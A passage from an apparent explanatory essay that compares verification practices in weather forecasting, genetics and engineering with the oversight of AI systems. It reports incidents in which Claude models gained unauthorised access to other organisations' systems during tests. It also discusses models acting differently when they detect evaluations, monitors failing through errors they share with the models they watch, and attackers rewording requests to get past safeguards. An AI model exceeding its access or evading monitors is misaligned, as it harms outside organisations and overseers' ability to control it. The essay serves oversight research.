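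Somebody also has to notice the failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 records, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

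Four incidents in 481 million records is not a useful estimate of the risk, because all four happened in tests that were connected to the internet by mistake, and few of the other records involved that situation. The search also relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

An average score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose system A makes a $100 mistake in 1% of its tasks, which costs $1 per task on average. System B makes such mistakes only a tenth as often, but once in ten million tasks it causes a billion dollars of damage, which adds $100 to its average cost per task. B would score better on almost any test of accuracy, and evaluators would need about 30 million runs to rule out the disaster. An AI agent can also cause harm itself, whereas a weather forecast that misses a deadly storm does not cause the storm.

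### Ensembles and shared errors

Weather forecasters compare the spread of an ensemble's forecasts with the weather that follows. These comparisons showed that the members of early ensembles shared the same faults.

People overseeing AI can ask several models to judge the same action, but models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

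Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful actions will get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they all share, at least 5% will get past all three, fifty times as many.

Agreement among models can therefore be treated as a probability only after somebody has compared it with outcomes. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it adds less independent evidence than one from a reviewer with different training would.

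### Stated confidence

Biologists can use AlphaFold's confidence scores because its developers compared them with the actual accuracy of its predictions for more than 10,000 protein chains. Developers can likewise compare a language model's stated confidence with the accuracy of its factual answers. In early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* reported this comparison for a set of very hard questions, and the gap was typically over 70 percentage points. The test exaggerated the gap because it left out questions that leading models could already answer.

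Ordinary grading encourages overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, removes that incentive.

Confidence in how a model will behave is harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says that hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that some of the resulting harms are "somewhat likely" to be prevented. Even if each phrase stood for an exact probability, nobody has thousands of past cases with known answers to calibrate them against.

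Another approach is to calculate how uncertainty in a model's parameters affects its output. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes how Peter Coveney, Wouter Edeling and colleagues did this for CovidSim, a simulation that influenced Britain's lockdown policy in 2020. They selected 60 of its 940 parameters and ran the model thousands of times with different plausible values. Only 19 of those mattered much, and three accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. In one scenario, the average predicted death toll across all runs was almost double that of the single run in a report by Imperial College London.

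Standard versions of this method can handle only about ten uncertain parameters, but a language model has billions, most with no known meaning. In October 2026 Coveney and Edeling proposed a way to estimate how uncertain weights affect some predictions without first finding out which weights matter. They have not yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's false statements.

### Scale tests and safety margins

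Matching the Reynolds number lets a small model in a wind tunnel stand in for a full-sized aircraft. Nobody knows a number that does this for small and large neural networks, though developers have found a partial substitute. A language model's average error in predicting the next word, called its loss L, falls smoothly as the computing power C used for training grows:

L = L₀ + a C^(−b)

The constants L₀, a and b come from fits to small models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss in this way from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If each doubling of computing power removes 5% of the loss above L₀, increasing it 10,000-fold (about 13.3 doublings) removes about half of that loss.

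But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the formula, like Kolmogorov's law for small eddies, does not cover the particular behaviour an overseer may need to know about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Engineers also leave a margin for what their tests miss. Aircraft structures, for example, normally have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. AI developers can leave a similar margin by setting a warning level below the level of ability they consider dangerous. The margin has to cover growth between tests. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and evaluators test for it every six, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. The warning level would then have to be about a third of the dangerous level, assuming the ability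 grows steadily and evaluators can measure it on a single scale.

### Fitted constants outside the tested range

Engineers use the k–ε model of turbulence for flows like those they have tested, and know several kinds of flow for which its constants fail. Nobody has a comparable way to tell how far a new request to an AI system is from the tested ones. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The wording matched that of a normal test, so nothing in the request showed that the situation was outside the intended range.

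The systems also keep changing. ECMWF had to retrain its weather network after upgrading the physical model that supplies its starting states. AI developers replace the whole system every few months, so overseers have to refit and retest their probes and monitors each time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, adapts to this pace by assessing each company's systems together at regular intervals instead of waiting for a public release.

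People adapt to AI systems as well. A storm does not change course because of the forecast, but someone who wants harmful help from a chatbot can keep rewording a request. If a safeguard stops 99% of such attempts and each new wording has an independent chance, 300 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Attackers then share what worked and increasingly target the conditions in which the safeguard fails. Its past success rate therefore predicts less and less reliably whether it will stop the next attack.

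### Strict thresholds and replication

The geneticists' threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ came from arithmetic, and a researcher with a promising result could not relax it. AI developers also set thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model whose abilities reach the level it calls High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. But people must judge what is sufficient, and the developer can revise the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its rules outdated in August and began to rewrite them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* also lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons.

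Developers may have good reasons for such changes, since they are still learning what the risks are. But a threshold offers less protection if the company it restricts can change it or decide when a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

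Replication could be easier than in genetics because two teams can test the same network instead of recruiting new volunteers. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their experiments on models from other companies and found similar behaviour, which suggests that the problem was not limited to Mythos 5. However, outsiders can't replicate a result without seeing the evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and expert evaluators important as well as access.

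### An independent model running alongside

Weather centres still run their physical models alongside the neural networks, and NOAA's combination of the two did better than either alone. Combining them works because the two kinds of model have different weaknesses, and because physicists know rules that any forecast must satisfy.

Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that this kind of prior knowledge makes generative AI reliable in science. Any model that produces detailed outputs will sometimes invent things. AlphaFold 3, for example, can show a detailed structure for part of a protein that has none. Scientists can still draw reliable conclusions if they use what they already know to filter or qualify the outputs. Rathkopf concludes that they can build such filters only in fields where that knowledge is mature.

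Some uses of AI meet this condition. When a model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a program that doesn't depend on the model's training can check every step. But nobody has a mature theory of how a language model will behave. Developers typically use one advanced AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary security software. The monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors. Access controls work without any information about the model's aims, so they fail for different reasons than the model does.

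Monitoring also depends on features of today's models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, some of which people might not notice. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the features that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

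| Practice | Why it worked in its home field | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tests | The answers were not yet public | Well for abilities, poorly for conduct |
| Daily scoring | Outcomes were frequent and soon known | Well for common errors, poorly for rare harms |
| Ensembles | Forecasters compared the spread with outcomes | Partly, because models share errors |
| Stated confidence | Developers had thousands of solved cases | Well for factual answers, not yet for conduct |
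| Scale tests | Matching one number made flows alike | For average error, not for particular behaviours |
| Fitted constants | Engineers knew which flows they had tested | Poorly, because the range is unclear and keeps moving |
| Strict thresholds | Arithmetic fixed the threshold | Poorly while developers can revise their own |
| Replication | Other groups had their own data | Well, if outsiders get access |
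| Physical model alongside | Its errors had different causes | Well where an independent check exists |

### Copying, rerunning and altering a network

Overseers can copy a neural network, give each copy the same situation, and change one detail at a time. Meteorologists can rerun past weather only in a model, which differs from the real atmosphere.

This makes true experiments possible. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 copies of a model in a scenario that contains a hint that it is a test, and 1,000 in the same scenario without the hint. If 5% of the first group and 8% of the second misbehave, the difference of 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1, would be good evidence that the hint affects behaviour. Researchers can also change the model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test, then check whether its behaviour changes. Such experiments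 could supply the estimate that cheema found missing. To separate causes in a similar way, geneticists had to rely on the natural randomisation of genes between siblings.

OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by rerunning a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged everything it missed to be low severity. But OpenAI chose situations it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen.

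A rerun also has to recreate the network's surroundings, and the model may detect differences if the copy is imperfect. Altering the network can have side effects too. For example, removing a model's internal signs of being in a test may make it differ in other ways from the model people use. Still, overseers can repeat these experiments easily, and weather forecasters have no equivalent in their daily work.

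### Embedded evaluators and safety cases

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports the terms. The evaluators have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

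These redactions can still be extensive. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone can compare an old weather forecast with the weather that followed.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR's published disagreement over the early-warning threshold is evidence that it won't simply endorse what Anthropic says. The objection about authority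 remains, because METR cannot make Anthropic do anything.

According to Anthropic, other developers also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a similar form. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The section also lists limitations, including that models may detect evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken every claim that depends on tests.

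The companies and their critics mostly trace these practices to other industries, not to the four sciences. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both cited the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on standards for managing AI risks, including ISO 42001. Marie Buhl and colleagues pointed to aviation and nuclear power when they proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

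An oil company can base much of its safety case on the known physics of fire and steel. An AI developer has no comparable theory and must rely more on tests and past behaviour. The methods of weather forecasters and geneticists could make that evidence stronger, for example by replacing "unlikely" with a probability that someone later checks against what happened. Without access like a bank examiner's, outsiders would see only the evidence that the developer chose to show them.
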